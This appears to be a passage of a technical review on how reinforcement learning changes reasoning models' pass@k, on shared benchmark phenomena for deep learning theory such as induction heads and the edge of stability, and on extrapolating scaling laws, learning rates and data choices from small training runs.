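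A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched almost completely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the questions, when its accuracy also rose fastest. By the end, the most common of 64 answers was correct about 5 percentage points more often than before, but pass@64 had fallen slightly. Zhao and colleagues measured pass@1 by taking the most likely token at each step and pass@64 by random sampling, so the two scores aren't points on the same pass@k curve.

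Some of the loss of variety depended on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty was ten times stronger, the model still gave some answers in ordinary language. It reached about the same pass@1, and pass@64 stayed stable.

The format that becomes dominant during reinforcement learning is usually the one that was most accurate after pretraining, but not always. One model was pretrained on TinyGSM and four repetitions of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but the TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and that format became dominant. With eight repetitions, the starting shares were similar and the TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant, and the model ended up less accurate than the one trained with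 four repetitions.

At 1 billion parameters, the model pretrained on all three collections shifted to answering in ordinary language, although this was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM answers were more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at answering in ordinary language, while smaller ones depend on simple code, which the grading program runs. That doesn't explain why the larger model shifted away from its most accurate format. From the 150-million-parameter model's results, one could correctly predict that one format would take over in the larger model, but not which one.

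The choice of algorithm mattered too. GRPO also led to a single format, though accuracy often collapsed before recovering. In expert iteration, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, fine-tuned the original base model on the correct ones, and repeated the process with answers from the fine-tuned model. This method shifted the model only mildly towards one format and produced smaller gains. A model pretrained on eight repetitions of TinyGSM reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

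Reinforcement learning must do more than select a format, because a model whose only collection of solved problems in pretraining was TinyGSM also improved. The 1-billion-parameter models also did better on the harder MATH-500 problems after reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions alone. The model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 rose from 33.4% to 43.6%, and the TinyGSM-only model rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. But both OpenMathInstruct collections include problems based on the MATH training set, so the models with the biggest gains had already been trained on similar problems.

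On AIME competition problems from 2022 to 2024, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@64 improved, the reverse of the pattern on GSM8K.

### Problems of known depth

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated all their data with a program, so they could set exactly how hard each problem was. The program builds a network of quantities linked by arithmetic operations, then describes it as a story about a zoo, schools or a film festival. The number of operations sets the problem's depth. In one example, the model has to work out from figures for other cities that Evervale City has 16 medical schools. The city has 22 schools in total and two more elementary schools than high schools, so it must have two high schools.

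A program checks the model's solution step by step and accepts it only if the final answer is right and every required quantity has the right value and comes from the right earlier quantities. Lucky guesses therefore don't count towards pass@k.

The model has 100 million parameters. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it with GRPO on about 200,000 problems drawn from one of four depth ranges.

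| Operations in the test problems | pass@128 before reinforcement learning | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Close to 100% | pass@1 rises, pass@128 doesn't |
| 11–14 | Above zero | pass@128 rises after training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | Close to zero | pass@128 rises after training on 11–14 operations |

They report gains in pass@128 of up to 42%. When they trained on the easiest or the hardest range, the reward soon stopped rising. They conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. To find such problems, they recommend choosing ones that the model fails on one attempt but solves within k attempts.

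The result for 15 to 20 operations is the best evidence in this section that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, because a model trained on 11 to 14 operations had never trained on longer problems in either stage. The result for 2 to 10 operations is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, since pass@128 had almost no room to rise.

Zhang and colleagues tested how pretraining affects reinforcement learning by varying the share of harder problems in the pretraining data while keeping the reinforcement learning fixed. A larger share always gave a better final model, but the gain from reinforcement learning was largest when the share was 20%. At that share, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points.

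They also tested whether a skill carries over to a new kind of story. In pretraining, zoo problems had 2 to 20 operations but school problems had only 2. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every depth. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model failed to transfer its skill to them. At 1%, it could solve even school problems with 20 operations.

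One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, so the model still saw many examples. The share needed also depends on what the examples contain. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered every depth, and the skill then transferred even with no school problems in reinforcement learning.

### Dividing compute with mid-training

Zhang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, in which the model learned from solved problems, mostly with 11 to 14 operations. To compare them fairly, they measured the compute for both on a common scale. Reinforcement learning takes about 10 floating-point operations per parameter for each token instead of the usual 6, because the model also writes the answer and a reference model processes it, which adds 2 operations each. With six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each, one problem takes as much compute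 as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

Spending 20% of the compute on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% gave the best pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20. The paper reports that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. But the benefit of mid-training depends on the budget and the measure, since reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on those problems when compute was equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more.

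Because the generator supplies every correct step, the researchers could also reward the steps themselves. This raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Part of the improvement is expected, because the test also requires every step to be right.

### How pretraining shapes the gains in chess

Shen and colleagues tested how the size of the pretraining run affects reinforcement learning in chess models. Between the two stages, they fine-tuned the models to reason by writing out possible continuations of the game. For each puzzle in the fine-tuning data, a pretrained model generated several lines of play. A program then merged the lines that began with the same moves into a tree and wrote out its branches one after another. Each example ended with the answer, which was the line that the chess engine Stockfish rated best.

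They then applied reinforcement learning to 36 pretrained checkpoints of models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. Over the range of compute they tested, a straight line described the results well:

R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on fairly hard puzzles, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R_ref is the score at a reference compute, C_ref, of 10²⁰ operations. B is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C.

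Pretraining loss on human games predicted the level, R_ref. The rank correlation was −0.93 with the reference set at 10¹⁶ operations and −0.99 at 10²⁰, so models with lower loss almost always scored higher after a lot of reinforcement learning. The rate of improvement, B, depended more on the amount of pretraining data, with a correlation of 0.84 between B and the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the fits, ten times as many tokens raised B by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the model pretrained on the most repetitions of TinyGSM gained the most from reinforcement learning.

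Shen and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing run from its model size and number of tokens. The typical error was 1.9 points. It rose to 4.8 points when they left out every run of the largest size, so predictions for much larger models would be risky.

The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because pass@1 can't exceed 100%. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models were already close to their limit and had a low B despite extensive pretraining.

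They also used the formula to estimate how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one, but small changes from that share made little difference to the predicted score.

These results are for pass@1. On pass@16, the 20-million-parameter model improved sharply at first, but the larger models stayed nearly flat or got slightly worse. For the larger models, more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning with the same compute.

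Shen and colleagues checked their findings on mathematical text using 14 checkpoints from one pretraining run, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens. The relationships for level and rate both reappeared, but loss falls as the number of tokens grows within a single run, so this experiment can't separate their effects on level and rate. They also report only pass@1 for these models, so they don't test whether pass@16 stays flat in language as it did in chess.

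### More than sharpening

In chess, researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move, so Shen and colleagues could test directly whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the existing probabilities. If it did, each move's new probability would be proportional to its old probability raised to some power α greater than 1, and the ranking of the moves by probability would stay the same. With α = 2, for example, probabilities of 60% and 40% would become 69% and 31%.

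The best fit for a 50-million-parameter model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning was α = 1.35, so its probabilities had become sharper on average. But sharpening accounted for only 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Shen and colleagues think this mixture explains why pass@1 rises without a consistent rise in pass@16.

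The model may still be able to find a move with a probability below 5%. A move with a probability of 4% will appear at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time. The probabilities are also averages over 128 samples of the model's reasoning, so training could change the order of the moves just by making some existing lines of reasoning more common. The test rules out uniform sharpening of the moves, but the model may still be selecting from reasoning it could already produce.

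### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which problems researchers test and how well pretraining has covered them.

| Test | Coverage in pretraining | Change at large k |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (Zhao and colleagues) | TinyGSM includes problems based on GSM8K's training questions | pass@64 flat or slightly lower |
| 2–10 operations (Zhang and colleagues) | Same depths | pass@128 flat, near its maximum |
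| 15–20 operations (Zhang and colleagues) | Shorter problems only | pass@128 higher, after training at the edge of competence |
| Chess puzzles (Shen and colleagues) | Human games, without those that reach a puzzle position | pass@16 higher for the smallest model, mostly flat for larger ones |

Zhang and colleagues explain Yue's finding by pointing out that Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and coding tests, which ordinary pretraining already covers well, so their results should resemble those for 2 to 10 operations. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it for models whose pretraining data are secret. The improvement in pass@64 on AIME is also consistent with it, if those problems were further from what the models had been trained on.

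The chess results fit less well, because pass@16 barely moved for the larger models even though they had plenty of room to improve on the harder puzzles. Part of the reason may be that 70% of the training puzzles came from the two easiest of the five classes, so most may have been too easy to be at the edge of the larger models' competence. Repeating the reinforcement learning with puzzles chosen separately for each model would test this.

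The answer also depends on what counts as a new ability. GRPO can only reinforce successes that the model already produces, but practice on problems the model sometimes solves can make longer ones solvable, as it did in the word problems. If solving these longer problems by chaining more familiar steps counts as a new ability, reinforcement learning created one. None of the three systems shows a model acquiring a basic operation that was missing from pretraining, and the failure to transfer to unfamiliar school problems suggests that this is much harder.

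### How closely the systems resemble frontier training

The models of Zhao and colleagues are the closest to ordinary language models, since they are trained on real mathematical documents and evaluated on a standard test. But reinforcement learning may favour one format unusually clearly in these models because the researchers supplemented the documents with up to three large collections, each in one rigid style. In a web corpus, thousands of styles overlap, and reinforcement learning might favour a blend of them.

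The word problems of Zhang and colleagues use a vocabulary of only 2,200 tokens, and every pretraining example includes a complete, correct solution, which most web text lacks. Their pretraining data also contain no problems with more than ten operations. Ordinary text has no such cutoff, so the limits of a frontier model's competence would be harder to locate and would differ between subjects.

Chess pretraining usefully resembles web pretraining because in both, the model imitates people who make mistakes. However, Shen and colleagues point out that chess reasoning doesn't depend on fluent language or knowledge of the world, and they advise against using their numbers as predictions for language models. They also accidentally left out a planned adjustment to help the models handle longer sequences in fine-tuning. Adding it helped the smaller models most, so the published results may exaggerate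 the advantage of larger ones.

Each system also uses a single kind of task with a checkable answer, whereas frontier developers train one model on many kinds. A format that becomes dominant because it suits arithmetic might make the same model worse at explaining its answer, and a test that scores only arithmetic would not detect this. Researchers could add a second task with a different reward to any of these systems and measure pass@k on both.

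## Shared phenomena for theories to explain

Studies of reinforcement learning disagree partly because they test different models on different problems. Theories of deep learning are even harder to compare, since theorists usually choose their own network, data and measure of success. One remedy would be a short list of measured regularities that every theory has to explain.

Physicists had something similar in spectra, the particular wavelengths of light that each element gives off when heated. In 1885 Johann Balmer published a formula for the visible lines of hydrogen, but nobody could explain why it worked. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom reproduced the lines, and he derived the formula's constant from known quantities such as the charge of the electron. The model failed for helium, and physicists replaced it with quantum mechanics in the 1920s. Because they all worked from the same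 measurements, they could see what Bohr's model got right and where it failed.

### Numbers that could prove a theory wrong

Deep learning has no agreed list like this. Much of Simon and colleagues' case for a theory could go into one, though they don't write one. They want a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics. It should start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check, and cover training, internal representations and final weights in a single account. It should also be intuitive, useful and explicit about where it stops applying.

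They apply the standard to one of their own beliefs, that finite networks approximate infinitely large ones. If this is true, finite size should save resources but usually make performance worse. They say the idea would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide.

Theorists prefer to explain phenomena that appear in many different systems, because the explanation is then unlikely to depend on the details of any one of them. For example, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same random noise. Large vision and language models also seem to develop similar internal representations, but this case is less clear because the measured similarity depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

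Simon and colleagues call the prediction of scaling exponents a "decisive test" of any theory of scaling laws. A theory would have to predict the exponents from the data, architecture and optimiser before anyone trains the models.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, care more about what models do than about aggregate quantities such as loss. They object to training a model first and patching its faults afterwards. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, but the model itself remained biased.

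One proposal is to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the last. The first is predicting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is intervening when a training run is heading toward a bad outcome. The third is designing a training procedure that reliably gives the model the properties researchers want.

Researchers can already predict a model's loss, but they predict other properties much less well. Nobody can yet reliably tell which particular sequences a large model will memorise before training it. Designing models to have chosen properties is further off. For example, no known training method makes an image generator show women in each profession at the rates found in official statistics, and matching the training images to those rates isn't enough.

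Biderman and colleagues stress that these abilities are only signs of understanding. A curve fitted to past runs can predict the next one without explaining anything, and a long enough search can find a good recipe without anyone knowing why it works. A shared list of phenomena would need the same caution, because a theory might reproduce the listed results without explaining them.

### Objections and replies

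The obvious objection to Simon and colleagues is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that the large models worth explaining are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences also took decades to develop. Others say that the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both.

A sceptic could add that most of the successes they describe are explanations of regularities that experimenters had already found. Their best practical example is a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reusing them on a wider one, but they concede that the theory concerns the limit of very wide networks and doesn't fully explain how well the method works in practice.

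Biderman and colleagues argue that engineering isn't enough, because engineers can't anticipate failures without theory. They answer the objection that networks are too complex for theory by pointing to partial theories that already make useful predictions. They also argue that leaving the research to AI systems may yield better models without better understanding. They accept that urgent safety problems need quick fixes, but want researchers to look for more robust methods too.

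As an example of such a method, they cite O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. That change to training succeeded without a theory of how models learn, so the result mainly supports intervening earlier and is weaker support for theory than it looks.

### What an entry needs

To help settle a dispute between theories, an entry on the list needs:

- an exact measurement, so that two teams with the same model get the same number;
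- a public system that shows the phenomenon, with its weights, data and code;
- a cheap reproduction, so that theorists can vary the conditions themselves;
- a numerical target, with the variation between seeds;
- a simple baseline to beat, such as a curve fitted without any theory;
- known conditions under which the phenomenon vanishes.

The last item matters because it rules out many theories. Even a theory that gets the number right is wrong if it also predicts the phenomenon in settings where it doesn't occur.

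### Measuring induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern, as in the "A B" recall problem that Canon layers make easier. At the second "A", it attends to the token that followed the first "A" and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a prefix-matching score to measure how closely an attention head behaves like an induction head. They give the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they record how much the head attends to the token that followed the same token in the first copy, and they average the results. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. Because the tokens are random, a high score can't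 come from learned associations between words that usually go together.

The attention score jumps early in training. Olsson and colleagues first described this change in 2022 and linked it to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt. The timing depends slightly on the measure. In one of the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, the share of repeated tokens predicted correctly rose a little later than the attention score, because a prediction counts as correct only when the model ranks the right token first.

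### A toy version with Markov chains

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the change in a much simpler setting in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained small transformers on Markov chains, which are sequences where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The sequences used two or three different symbols, and the probabilities were drawn at random for each sequence, so the model had to work them out from the sequence itself.

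Suppose the sequence so far is *a b a a b a b b a*. The letter *b* makes up four of the nine letters, so a model that ignored their order would give it a probability of about 44%. But *b* followed three of the four earlier *a*'s. An ideal induction head gives it the observed share:

probability of *b* after *a* = (times *b* followed *a*) / (times anything followed *a*) = 3/4

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives this formula for the general case. The best possible estimate is slightly closer to 50%. When all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, it adds one to each symbol's count, which gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%.

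During training, the transformers first gave every symbol the same probability. They then predicted from the frequencies of single symbols and stayed near that solution for a long time. Finally, the loss dropped suddenly to almost the lowest possible level as they began to use pairs of symbols. By then, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. One-layer transformers never began to use pairs.

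Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate solution helps by training models on chains in which single-symbol frequencies carried no useful information. These models learned much faster to use pairs, even when tested on the original chains, so the simpler solution seems to delay the better one.

Their analysis of a simplified network suggests that the change is sudden because the first layer gets almost no useful signal until the second has moved towards its correct weights. Both can then improve together. Their proof that two training steps suffice uses especially informative chains for the second step, so it doesn't describe ordinary training exactly. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also points out that the study assumes unlimited data and doesn't examine how robust the trained model is to changes in the distribution of chains.

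### From the toy to ordinary text

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text and included Pythia checkpoints in their analysis. The number of updates before induction heads appear followed

updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each. Model size made no significant difference. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, which falls between the public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. The earliest OLMo checkpoints they considered come after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch the change.

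This formula rules out any theory in which the heads always appear after a fixed number of updates or a fixed number of tokens. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size from 4 to 512 cuts the number of updates about sixfold and raises the number of tokens about 21-fold. But the formula is only a fit, and no theory yet explains its exponents, 0.37 and 0.62.

The fit is also less certain than the 0.986 correlation between predicted and observed token counts suggests. Both counts include the batch size multiplied by the context size, so they could correlate strongly even if the formula predicted the number of updates poorly. Six combinations of batch and context size gave similar results with three seeds each, which is better evidence that the measurement is stable.

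In the same study, the heads did not form when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter, or when the text had too few repeated pairs. The researchers also generated text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared after starting a pair (frequency) and how often the same partner followed it again (reliability). The heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9. With the two values swapped, the text had the same number of repeated pairs but the heads did not form, apparently because copying the earlier partner would usually have been wrong.

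A toy task can explain how a mechanism forms and still give the wrong direction for an effect in real text. Longer contexts made the heads appear after fewer updates in ordinary text, but delayed the change in a synthetic recall task studied by Zucchet and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer stretch of text provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, while a longer context in the recall task mainly makes the search harder.

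The Markov chains offer an explanation for the sudden change and the need for two layers. The models trained on text show when the change happens and which properties of the text it requires, and Pythia shows that it also happens in ordinary models with billions of parameters. None of this explains all in-context learning. Biderman and colleagues call induction heads a success story, but cite later findings that in-context learning can fade during training and that models rely less on the heads once they have memorised a task. The entry should therefore cover how the heads form and treat in-context learning as a separate problem.

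### Three other candidates

**Scaling exponents** are the most ambitious candidate because they depend on the data, the architecture and the optimiser. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet predict them reliably in realistic settings, though Cagnetta and colleagues have derived data exponents for two corpora from text statistics. Exponents are also hard to measure because their values change with the assumed floor of the loss. A theory can easily match one exponent by luck, so theorists should have to predict exponents for several corpora with the same method.

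**Loss-curve collapse** is measured over the whole training run. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) subtracts the floor from each loss curve and rescales the curve so that its final loss and final compute both equal 1. Suppose a small model's loss above the floor is 0.8 halfway through training and 0.4 at the end, while a large model's is 0.4 halfway and 0.2 at the end. After rescaling, both losses are 2 at the halfway point, so the curves match there.

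In the study's transformers, which were trained on images, the loss curves for different model sizes collapsed onto one curve. For much of training, they differed by less than a single model's loss varied between random seeds. The collapse requires training each model for the same multiple of its compute-optimal length, the length that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. Ordinary scaling laws already imply a collapse under that condition, so the harder thing to explain is the shape of the shared curve, which changes with the learning-rate schedule.

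**The edge of stability** has the simplest quantitative description of these phenomena. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. When researchers train a typical network on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises and then stays near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it levels off near 200.

A simple calculation explains why 2/η matters. If the loss is λx²/2, its slope is λx, and one training step changes x to

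x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so it shrinks towards the minimum. With λ = 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so it swings more and more widely. Simon and colleagues explain that in a real network, these swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which reduces the sharpness. Theorists still can't explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The theory also doesn't yet fully cover the small batches and more complicated optimisers that developers use to train language models.

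| Candidate | Numerical target | Baseline to beat | When it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Update at which they form | The fitted formula | One layer, very short contexts, unreliable repetition |
| Scaling exponents | Exponents for several corpora | Exponents fitted to smaller runs | Not well established |
| Loss-curve collapse | Shape of the shared curve | Ordinary scaling law | Training lengths out of proportion to the compute-optimal ones |
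| Edge of stability | Sharpness near 2/η | The calculation for a simple quadratic loss | Training ends before sharpness reaches 2/η |

Induction heads are the most complete entry, and training a 50-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes only about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The edge of stability is probably the easiest to reproduce but the furthest from how developers train language models.

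### A common apparatus

Theorists could share a training recipe as well as a list. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on web text as fast as possible on the same hardware, and they publish their code. A theorist who used one of these recipes could test ideas on a well-tuned model that others could retrain cheaply. Muon, one of the optimisers whose advantage Simon and colleagues list as an open question, became known through this contest.

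But the contest rewards speed rather than understanding. Each record can change several things at once, and a trick that saves time on one small model may not help a larger one. To turn the contest into a shared experimental system, researchers would have to freeze one version, keep a simpler version alongside it, and save early checkpoints from several seeds.

### Fitting theories to the list

A fixed list of phenomena can lead researchers to build theories that explain only the phenomena on it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that this already happens with puzzles such as grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. For many prominent puzzles, the paper finds little evidence that they occur in real applications, yet researchers invent a separate explanation for each. It argues that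 such puzzles are still useful for refining broader theories.

As a safeguard, the maintainers of the list could withhold some measurements. For example, they could publish when induction heads form for half of the batch sizes and ask theorists to predict the rest. They could also add new corpora and architectures after a theory is public, so that theorists can't adjust it to fit them.

Ideally, a theory should also predict something that nobody had thought to measure. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue to match, which biologists found more than four decades later. The Markov-chain study by Edelman and colleagues had a small success of this kind. Their calculations implied that, on the way to the solution, the first layer would attend more to symbols an odd number of positions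 back, although only the immediately preceding symbol is useful. They then found the same pattern in real transformers.

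## How well small training runs predict large ones

No theory can yet predict the outcome of a large training run, so developers have to extrapolate from small ones. They use small runs to estimate the large model's loss, set its learning rate, choose its training data and guess what it will be able to do. Researchers have checked these uses by training larger models as well, and found small runs much more reliable for some uses than for others.

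### Loss

To extrapolate a scaling law, researchers train models of several sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to the final losses, and use it to calculate the loss of a larger run. The usual formula is

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Fitting the formula gives values for E, A, B, a and b. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, the formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training tokens. With the best division, the loss above E falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b). If a and b are both 0.3, this power is −0.15, so a thousand times as much compute cuts the loss above E to about 35% of its former size.

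The two best-known studies disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, which led developers to train several large models on too little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and whether to tune each model size separately.

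Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that poor tuning is the main reason scaling laws fitted to small models fail. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. For each size, they tried random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, the best losses followed no usable law. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and it predicted the larger model accurately only with 256.

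Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, four random tries have a 73% chance of finding such a combination for the larger model, while the smaller model needs 16 tries for the same chance. But each try with the smaller model takes under an hour on one graphics processor.

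Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far from the data. Suppose C is compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run, and consider two invented laws:

L = 2.0 + 2.0 × C^(−0.15)

L = 1.5 + 2.5 × C^(−0.1106)

For C between 1 and 100, the two curves differ by at most about 0.02, so a little noise could make either one the better fit. At C = 1,000,000, they differ by 0.2, mostly because they have different floors. Lourie and colleagues found the same problem when they fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The laws agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

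They then used small runs to compare two places for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. "Pre-norm" puts them before each attention or feed-forward component, and "post-norm" puts them after it. Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes tested. But the extrapolated laws predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each design had its own floor, and that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. Developers had settled on pre-norm years earlier, so the researchers knew which answer to expect. A stronger test would use a design choice that is still unsettled.

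This method also requires every model to train on the same data. Models with equal loss then tend to have similar abilities, so a researcher can improve the loss without predicting each ability separately. Models trained on different corpora can have the same loss but different abilities, so a developer can't use the method to choose a corpus.

### Learning rates

A learning rate that works well on a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. In a layer of width n, each neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Adam, a common optimiser, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step changes the sum by about η × n times the size of a typical input, and doubling the width doubles that change.

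The maximal update parametrization, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, cancels this effect. For the weights inside the network, the rule with Adam is

η for the wide model = η for the narrow model × (narrow width / wide width)

If the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.01, the rule gives 0.000625 at width 4,096. The input embeddings keep their original rate, and the method also rescales the initial weights and the output layer. A developer can then search for the best rate on the narrow model and rescale it for the wide one. Simon and colleagues count this tuning method among the practical successes of theory.

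The calculation covers only width. A large model usually also has more layers, trains on more tokens and uses bigger batches, and the rule doesn't imply that the best learning rate stays the same when those change. Later versions of the rule correct for some of these changes. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, causes another problem. In the common form of Adam, the shrinkage is proportional to the learning rate, so dividing the rate by 16 also makes the decay 16 times weaker unless the developer adjusts it separately.

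Other developers fit a scaling law directly to the best learning rates. Lourie and colleagues suggest that many such methods work reasonably well because larger models are less sensitive to their settings. If so, a successful transfer is only weak evidence for the theory behind it, since a somewhat wrong rate would also have done well. None of Lourie and colleagues' attempts to model how the effect of the settings changes with size consistently beat the assumption that it does not change.

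### Choosing the training data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small runs rank 25 corpora. Some are well-known collections of web text, and others are mixtures or filtered versions of them. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, the second and third runs stopped at a quarter of the main run's compute, but all the 1-billion-parameter models ran in full. The project took about 820,000 processor-hours, or $1.64 million at $2 an hour.

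The researchers ranked the corpora by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Ranking the corpora with the 150-million-parameter models instead gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, meaning that the two sizes agreed on the better corpus in about 240 of the 300 possible pairs. A 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

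In the same study, none of eight methods for extrapolating scaling laws from several small model sizes gave better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. This is surprising, because one corpus sometimes overtakes another as models grow, and only extrapolation can anticipate that. Errors in fitting the curves probably cancelled out this advantage.

How well small models predicted the ranking depended heavily on the test. On ARC-Easy, they could predict it with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only useful predictions came from partly trained models of the target size.

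The choice of measure also mattered, because accuracy can miss gradual progress in small models. When Magnusson and colleagues instead averaged the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, they could predict over 80% of the decisions on five well-known tests with 0.01% of the target compute, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters. Two of the five were the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, where the small models' accuracy was useless for prediction. On mathematics tests, the predictions remained close to chance. Accuracy became the better measure once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target compute.

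### Tests that separate models

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a way to find out in advance which tests are useful for such comparisons:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over a model's last few checkpoints / average score

The signal is the spread in scores among models of similar size trained on different corpora, and the noise is how much a single model's score typically varies between its last checkpoints. If the scores range from 30% to 36% and the noise is 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6 / 0.5, or 12.

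In the *DataDecide* models, neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. Another experiment used 20 models with 1 billion parameters, half with different initial weights and half with different data orders. Tests that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between checkpoints of one run. A researcher can therefore identify noisy tests from one run's checkpoints without training extra seeds, but still needs those seeds to find out how unusual a particular run is, as the two outliers in PolyPythias showed.

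One way to improve a test is to score it in bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability divided by the answer's length in bytes. If a model gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/16, the score is 4 bits divided by 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. The table compares this measure with the test's usual score, accuracy or a similar metric. Decision accuracy is for using models with 150 million parameters to predict results at 1 billion.

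| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score → bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score → bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 21.0 → 64.6 | 93% → 93% |
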